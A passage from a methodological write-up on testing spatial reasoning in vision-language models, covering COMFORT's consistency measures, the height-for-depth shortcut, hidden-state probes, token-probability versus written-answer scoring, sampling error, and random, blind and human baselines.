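The responder that halves every distance is consistent and wrong, but its answers change with the true distances, and multiplying them by 2 would make them all correct. ViewDiag includes an error score that rescales each model's answers by the best single factor. Rescaling cut the error of VILA1.5-3B, another vision-language model, from 15.14 to 6.84 metres, so the scale of its answers caused much of its error. A lower error after rescaling doesn't prove that a model's answers change with the scene, because rescaling also lowers the error of a responder that gives the same badly chosen distance every time.

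Sliding the same object is a stronger control than comparing existing pairs with different true distances. In existing pairs, the objects and rooms differ too, so a model could do fairly well by relying on how far apart a sofa and a coffee table usually are.

### Why far objects look high

A test can also change something that usually goes along with the answer while the answer itself stays fixed. For a level camera at height H above a flat floor, an object on the floor at distance Z appears below the horizon by

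fH / Z

where f is the camera's focal length. An object at 3 metres therefore appears twice as far below the horizon as one at 6 metres. Farther objects on the floor are higher in the picture, and a model can learn to use height in place of distance.

Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, found that ordinary tests reward this shortcut. In CV-Bench, which uses photographs, the farther object is clearly higher in 363 of the 600 depth questions and clearly lower in 65. A model that called the higher object farther, and guessed when the heights were close, would be right about 75 per cent of the time (calculated from these counts). COMFORT's front and behind questions have the same problem, because its camera looks down at objects on a floor.

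Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel, a computer-generated corridor with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling, to separate height from distance. One object is always farther from the camera than the other. Each takes 16 positions around the tunnel, giving a 16 × 16 grid of layouts with the same depth order. Each layout has 12 scenes with different colours, shapes, sizes and lighting, making 3,072 pictures in total.

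Each picture has four questions, which ask whether each of the two objects is closer than the other and whether it is farther. Two of the correct answers are yes and two are no. The score for a question is the probability of yes when the correct answer is yes, and 1 minus that probability when the correct answer is no. A responder that gives every question the same probability of yes therefore averages exactly 0.5 in every cell of the grid.

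Min and colleagues then compare layouts in which the farther object is higher with layouts in which it is lower. The first three rows below are calculated for imaginary responders. The labels "+ 400k" and "+ 2M" give the number of extra spatial training examples.

| Model or responder | Mean score | Farther object higher | Farther object lower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
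| Height only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.36 | +0.42 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 | +0.03 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B + 400k | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.54 | +0.27 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B + 2M | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.75 | +0.13 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.07 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's mean is close to a constant responder's, but the grid shows that its answers depend strongly on where the objects are in the picture. Before its extra training, NVILA-Lite-2B had the smallest gap of these models, but only because its answers carried almost no information about depth. After training on 400,000 examples, it did better on both kinds of layout, but its gap became eight times as large, so the training would look harmful if judged by the gap alone.

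Molmo-7B with 80,000 training examples seems to have begun giving the same answer every time. When Min and colleagues scored written answers instead of probabilities, it got exactly 50.0 per cent on both kinds of layout, for a gap of 0. They warn against misreading a similar result in a version of the test that varies the objects' size, where the Qwen2.5-VL-3B models hardly responded to size but were also close to chance on depth.

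Turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2's written answers from 61.3 per cent in its default setting to 95.3 per cent, and reduced its gap from 12.0 to 5.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.9 per cent and did slightly better when the farther object was lower. Stronger models can therefore largely avoid the height shortcut.

A high score still doesn't prove that a model perceives depth. In a tunnel, distant objects appear closer to the centre of the picture wherever they are on the walls. A model could use the rule "closer to the centre means farther" instead of "higher means farther", and it would always be right when the difference in depth is large enough. Varying the tunnel's width along its length, or adding objects that float away from the walls, would test whether a model relies on this rule.

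Of COMFORT's stability measures, variant spread across the layouts would detect the height shortcut in the tunnel, but prediction noise could miss it. The height-only responder switches between certain yes and certain no on the same question, which gives a spread of about 0.5. But if one object went round the tunnel and the yes probability rose and fell gradually with its height, the curve would be a smooth wave with almost no noise.

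### What the internal measures add

Min and colleagues also measured how models represent direction. They asked each question twice with the objects swapped, such as "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?", and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They did this for many photographs and computed two numbers:

- Coherence is the average cosine similarity of these differences, after they reversed the ones for the opposite relation. The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. High coherence means that the model represents "farther" in much the same way from one photograph to the next.
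- The entanglement index is higher when the difference for "far" resembles that for "above" and the difference for "close" resembles that for "below".

Every model listed had lower coherence for distance than for left/right or above/below. Distance coherence on SpatialTunnel correlated with accuracy on photographs in which the farther object is lower in the image (0.76 on one test and 0.80 on another). Low distance coherence therefore gives some warning of failures that would not show up in a test full of typical photographs. But many of the models are versions of the same three with different amounts of training, so the correlation is based on fewer independent cases than the number of models suggests.

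The entanglement index is less useful on its own. The original Molmo-7B has the lowest value listed, 0.28, compared with 0.36 for RoboRefer-2B. Yet on EmbSpatial-Bench, a test with indoor scenes, Molmo answered only 35 per cent of the questions correctly when the farther object was lower, compared with 60 per cent for RoboRefer. Two directions can be unrelated because the model separates them well or because it barely represents one of them. Molmo's coherence for distance is only 0.08, which suggests that its index is low because it barely represents distance.

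Neither number shows that the model uses the information when it answers. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct above/below answer from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe was right 94 per cent of the time, but the model's own answers were no more accurate with the picture than with a blank grey one. Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the model's habit of answering "above".

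Changing the hidden states gives stronger evidence. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) rendered scenes in which the nearer object was higher. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the nearer object only 42.8 per cent of the time, while a probe on its representations of the two objects got the depth order right in 99.0 per cent of cases. When they strengthened the depth order found by the probe, without using the correct answer, the model's accuracy rose to 71.4 per cent. Changes in random directions did not produce a similar gain.

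So the model had usable information about depth, but its answer still followed height. This explanation fits some models better than others, since the same change raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy only from 34.0 to 37.6 per cent. The change also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on CV-Bench's depth questions from 95.7 to 93.5 per cent.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, looked for the source of the height shortcut. A vision-language model divides a picture into small patches and gives each a code for its row and column. They reversed the row codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, top to bottom, without changing the pixels. This changed 51 per cent of the depth answers that had followed the height rule and 17 per cent of those that had gone against it. Shuffling the row codes produced the same pattern, but a weaker effect. The shortcut therefore depends on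 intact row codes, but the experiment can't show that the model treated the reversed codes as a reversed scene.

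## Repeating the test: other ways of reading the answer, random trials and runs without the picture

Calculating region-parsing error and prediction noise requires the probability of a yes answer for every picture. Zhang and colleagues derive it from the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and also use it to measure accuracy, so COMFORT never grades a written answer. This method works for open models that answer immediately, but less well for models that begin with a different word, reason first, or run behind an interface that hides the probabilities.

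### Token probabilities and written answers

The case for token probabilities comes from research on language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate it with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A direct test compares the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" as the next word. A prompted test asks the model which word is most likely to come next. Across six models and four tasks, the direct method generally did as well as prompting or better. Results from the two methods agreed less as the prompts became less like plain word prediction. A model may therefore fail a prompted test even when its probabilities favor the grammatical word.

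COMFORT's formula follows Hu and Levy, but its yes probability is only partly a direct measurement. In their grammar tests, Hu and Levy count it as prompting to ask a model whether a sentence is good and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Their direct method compares the probabilities of two whole sentences. For a picture of two balls, it would compare the caption "The red ball is to the left of the blue ball" with the same caption using "right". A model's tendency to answer yes couldn't affect that comparison, though a general preference for the word "left" could.

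The first token can also indicate a different answer from the one a user reads. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in six chat models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama2-7b-Chat's most likely first token indicated a different option from its written answer in 51.4 per cent of cases. Its accuracy was 41.0 per cent when scored by the written answer and 34.9 per cent when scored by the first token. For Mixtral, the best of the six, the mismatch was 9.0 per cent and the two accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other.

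Some mismatches arose because a model began with "Sure" or refused to answer. Others came from the prompt. When the prompt's worked example ended in "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-Chat's first token favoured C about 85 per cent of the time. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable when the prompt changed, except in a model whose first token and written answer matched. All these models are old and text-only, so the rates are out of date, but the same problem can affect any model that doesn't start with its answer.

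COMFORT divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so the result doesn't show how likely the model was to give either answer. A model that nearly always starts its answer with "The", and gives 0.0009 to "Yes" and 0.0001 to "No", gets the same yes probability of 0.90 as one that gives them 0.54 and 0.06. Publishing the combined probability beside the yes probability would distinguish the two cases.

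### Models that reason first

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of "Yes" depends on what it has just written. If the question is whether the ball is on the left, "Yes" will be almost certain in a run where the model concludes that it is, and very unlikely in a run where it concludes that the ball is on the right. The equivalent of COMFORT's yes probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and one run provides only one sample.

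In the changed-picture test from *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, between 84.0 and 97.7 per cent of answers followed the model's earlier reasoning instead of the new picture. The probability of a "yes" measured after the reasoning would mostly reflect that reasoning. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using token probabilities only for models that don't reason before answering, and repeated answers for the rest.

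Evaluators also may not be able to get token probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its models. Hong and Quan left closed models out of their study because their method needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step. COMFORT needs probabilities for only two tokens, "Yes" and "No", so an interface that lists only the few most likely tokens would be enough if both were among them. Providers can change what they return, so an evaluation should report the date and the exact interface used.

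### Counting yes answers

The substitute is to ask the same question k times in separate conversations and take the share of yes answers. If the model's true yes probability is p, the standard error of that share, which is its typical distance from p by chance, is

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / k ]

At p = 0.5 and k = 10, the standard error of the share is 0.16. Two neighbouring positions with the same probability could easily get shares of 0.4 and 0.7, and this difference would add to prediction noise as if it were jaggedness in the model.

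The figures below show how much error this adds for the perfect graded responder, whose yes probability follows the cosine curve and whose true error on each measure is 0. All figures are calculated from the formulas, with errors multiplied by 100 as in COMFORT's tables.

| Answers per question | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Cosine error | Symmetry error | Opposition error | Answers needed for COMFORT-BALL |
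|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 11.2 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 7,200 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 21,600 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 72,000 |

With ten answers per question, this flawless responder would look less consistent than XComposer2, whose opposition error is 13.7 after correcting the column order in COMFORT's table. The responder's prediction noise could reach about 11, depending on the filter.

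Sampling adds little noise for a model that almost always gives the same answer to the same question, because the variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer, is close to 0. A table that uses token probabilities for open models and sampled answers for closed ones would therefore put closed models whose answers change gradually at a disadvantage.

Some of the error added by sampling can be removed. If s is the share of yes answers in k trials at a position, then s(1 − s)/(k − 1) equals the squared standard error on average. Subtracting the mean of this quantity over all positions from the squared cosine error, before taking the root, removes the expected contribution of sampling. This works on the original shares, but it is more complicated after normalization, which stretches the noise along with the signal.

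Accuracy needs far fewer repeats than an error based on squared distances from a curve, because lucky and unlucky answers to different questions cancel out, while squared distances only add up. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

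Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to 0 to remove noise, because doing so changes what the test measures. At temperature 0, a model always chooses its most likely token, so the perfect graded responder would become the perfect yes/no responder, and its cosine error would rise from 0 to 24.0.

### What 30 random trials can show

Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-4o's opposition error as not significantly better than 30 random trials. The trials show what a random responder scores and how much that score varies, but not how much GPT-4o's score would vary with other objects or on a second run.

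The published table gives only the average of the trials, but the spread can be calculated from the formulas. The opposition error has a standard deviation of about 4 points for one pair of random curves, and would have one of about 1.3 points for a trial covering all of COMFORT-BALL. The published random accuracy of 50.9 per cent suggests that the trials were smaller than this, since an average of 30 full-sized trials would nearly always fall within 0.7 points of 50.

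GPT-4o scores 43.1 on this measure, 1.1 points below the random average of 44.2, so a random responder would often do as well. However, GPT-4o's accuracy of 89.2 per cent on the same pictures rules out random answering.

Thirty trials also limit the strength of a positive result. If none matches a model's score, the usual estimate of the probability of matching it by chance is 1/31, or 3.2 per cent. If one does, the estimate is 2/31, or 6.5 per cent, which is above the conventional 5 per cent threshold. Testing nine models at once calls for a stricter threshold, which 30 trials can't reach. Random trials take very little computing time, so a tester could run 10,000.

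### 720 cases, one pair of balls

The uncertainty in a model's measured accuracy depends on the number of independent test cases. If the 720 cases of COMFORT-BALL were independent, the standard error of GPT-4o's accuracy would be √(0.892 × 0.108 / 720), or 1.2 points. XComposer2's 3.2-point lead over GPT-4o would have a standard error of 1.5 points and would just pass the usual test of significance.

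But the cases aren't independent. They come from 36 arrangements of the same two balls, each with five variants and four questions per variant. A model that has trouble when one ball partly hides the other may fail many of the 20 cases for an arrangement where this happens.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which takes account of how far scores within a group rise and fall together. If every group has m cases and any two cases in a group have correlation r, it is approximately

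clustered error = ordinary error × √[ 1 + (m − 1)r ]

Miller computed the standard error with this grouping taken into account for real models on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 within each group of ten. With the same correlation in COMFORT-BALL's groups of 20, the standard error of XComposer2's lead would rise from 1.5 to 3.8 points, which is more than the lead. This last figure is calculated, and it is reliable only if the correlation from MGSM also holds for COMFORT-BALL.

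When the same pictures are hard for two models, taking the difference between their scores on each picture gives a more precise comparison because it removes the effect of the shared difficulty. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. The comparison must still account for the grouping, including that of repeated answers, because ten answers to one question give less information than answers to ten different questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes both corrections.

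With only one pair of objects, the variation between pairs is unknown, and no formula can make up for that. COMFORT-CAR has ten relata, so it gives some idea of the variation.

### The best of several tries

A random responder averages 50 per cent on yes/no questions, but the luckiest of several does better. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t prompts with the expected best of t random responders. If F(x) is the probability that one random responder gets at most x of n questions right, the expected best accuracy is

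(1/n) × Σ x [ F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t ]

adding over x from 0 to n. For 100 yes/no questions and ten tries, it is 57.5 per cent.

Six small models were each tested on 16 tasks with up to 200 sets of worked examples. The best set scored higher than ordinary guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it didn't beat the best score from the same number of random guessers.

COMFORT-BALL has 180 cases for each relation. The best of nine models answering at random would be expected to score between 55 and 56 per cent on one relation, so a tester who picks out the best of nine models should allow for a score that high from luck alone. This allowance shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 1,000 questions, random guessing takes more than 10,000 tries to reach 57.5 per cent. The allowance is also unnecessary if the tester chooses a prompt on one set of questions and reports its score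 on another.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what their overall proportions would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For yes/no answers, chance agreement is the product of the two yes rates plus the product of the two no rates. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means complete agreement.

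Hong and Quan had two people classify models' responses. On whether a response committed to an answer, the two agreed 91.3 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. These figures imply chance agreement of about 65 per cent:

(0.913 − 0.652) / (1 − 0.652) = 0.75

They agreed less often (90.0 per cent) on whether the answer had changed when the picture went blank, but kappa was higher (0.84) because the answers to that question were more evenly spread, so chance agreement was only about 38 per cent.

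Kappa can also compare a model with an answer key. On COMFORT, the always-yes responder agrees with the key 47.2 per cent of the time. Since it never answers no, its chance agreement is also 47.2 per cent, and its kappa is 0. The adjusted accuracy in *Geometric Parrots* gives it minus 12 per cent, because that formula subtracts the accuracy of the best constant answer, regardless of how often the model gives each answer. Kappa is better for testing whether answers follow the picture at all, and adjusted accuracy is better for testing whether they are more accurate than a constant answer.

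When question types have different base rates, kappa can still be above zero for a responder that bases its answers only on the wording. COMFORT avoids this because all its relations have the same base rate.

### Baselines stronger than guessing

Most spatial tests use photographs or videos and are less evenly balanced than COMFORT. They need baselines that exploit whatever the questions give away.

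| Baseline | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The most frequent answer to each type of question | "It beats guessing, so it used the picture" |
| The same model without the picture | "It scores well with pictures, so it sees well" |
| A text-only model trained on the test's questions | "Its score rose after training, so its spatial ability improved" |
| People | "It scores badly, so it fails at something easy" |

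*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a set of 13 tasks about objects made of coloured blocks and scenes of simple shapes. Always giving the most frequent answer to each task scores 36.7 per cent on average. The best of 16 models scored 51.5 per cent and people scored 70.0. On one task, whether an object has a column taller than a given height, the best model scored 90.0 per cent, but always giving the same answer scores 77.0.

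A constant answer can also beat models when the answer is a number. Twelve open models estimated how many blocks of each colour an object had, and were off by 0.80 blocks on average. Always giving the average count for that colour would have been off by 0.69 blocks.

**The model without the picture.** A tester can send the question alone or replace the picture with a blank one. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro this way. The models averaged 58.8 per cent with the pictures and 53.8 per cent without them, while guessing would score about 37 per cent. They therefore kept roughly three quarters of their advantage over guessing when they had only the words of the questions (calculated from the published differences).

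Other tests depend much more on the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models scored 34 to 61 points lower on the basic questions without it. *HumanVQA* (2026) found accuracies of 57 to 94 per cent with the picture and 49 to 60 per cent without it. It also rescored each model on only the questions the model had missed without the picture, which removes many questions whose wording gives away the answer.

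Each COMFORT question appears with all 36 positions, so a model that sees only the words can't expect to beat the 52.8 per cent accuracy of always answering no, whatever it knows about balls or cars. Running the models with a blank picture would still show how much of their lean towards yes comes from the wording.

A low score without the picture doesn't prove that the wording of the questions contains no clues to the answers, since the model may decline to guess. Shown a black image, Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer to 1.1 per cent of Hong and Quan's questions and Molmo2-4B to 99.4 per cent, though their accuracies with real pictures were only 4.5 points apart. On the spatial questions, the nine models together made up an answer 48.7 per cent of the time. A fair run without the picture has to either make every model choose an option or report refusals separately.

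The reverse error is also possible. In a BedBench variant whose options had a fixed layout, one model scored 100 per cent without images by always choosing the third option. Shuffling the options would have revealed this pattern.

A text-only model trained on similar questions can learn regularities in a test that an untrained model may miss. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such regularities in CV-Bench and in VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2.

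GPT-4o hardly benefited from these patterns. Without pictures, it scored 44.8 per cent on CV-Bench, where guessing gets 41.8. Brown and colleagues then divided each test into five parts and scored a text-only model on each part after training it on the questions and answers in the other four. Training raised the model's average score from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench and from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench. These scores give partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's accuracy, but the gains show how much a model can learn from the questions and answers alone.

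The same thing happens in ordinary training. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, which takes video, on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates:

| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After training, on the filtered test | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

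The score with video rose by 20.4 points and the score without video rose by 18.8, so most of the apparent improvement in spatial ability needed no video. The filtered test leaves out 54 per cent of the questions because their answers were easy to predict. Removing as many at random left the difference between the scores with and without video at 12.4 points, so the choice of questions mattered. Filtering also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7 per cent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3 per cent of the easy ones, so scores on the full and filtered tests aren't comparable.

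Neither baseline run without the picture detects shortcuts that depend on the picture. For example, a model that assumes the object higher in the image is farther away will fail without the image, even though it isn't judging depth.

A human score shows how hard the questions are and whether the answer key makes sense. *Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,679 answers from 54 people, about three for each of 559 questions on tasks such as mental rotation and paper folding. People got 76.8 per cent right, while 32 models averaged 28.4 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The models' low scores therefore reflect a real weakness, but a model that scored 77 per cent would match an average person.

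Scores from small groups are imprecise. In BedBench, 30 volunteers each answered one question per task. When asked to count the blocks of every colour, 93.3 per cent answered correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 98 per cent (calculated from these figures). That is precise enough to show that the best model, at 7.2 per cent, was far behind the volunteers, but a sample this small could not separate two models scoring 85 and 95 per cent.

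Human scores also depend on the format. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) asked the same 1,400 questions with four options and with open answers. People scored 87.6 per cent with options and 64.9 per cent without, while GPT-5-mini scored 54.3 and 40.9. The loss of lucky guesses could account for the model's whole drop, but only for part of people's. Subtracting what guessing adds lowers the multiple-choice scores to 83 for people, still well above their open-answer score, and to 39 for GPT-5-mini, slightly below its open-answer score (calculated, assuming that anyone who doesn't know the answer picks an option at random).

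COMFORT has no human scores for its pictures, so it is unclear how closely even a person would match its half-circle answer key.
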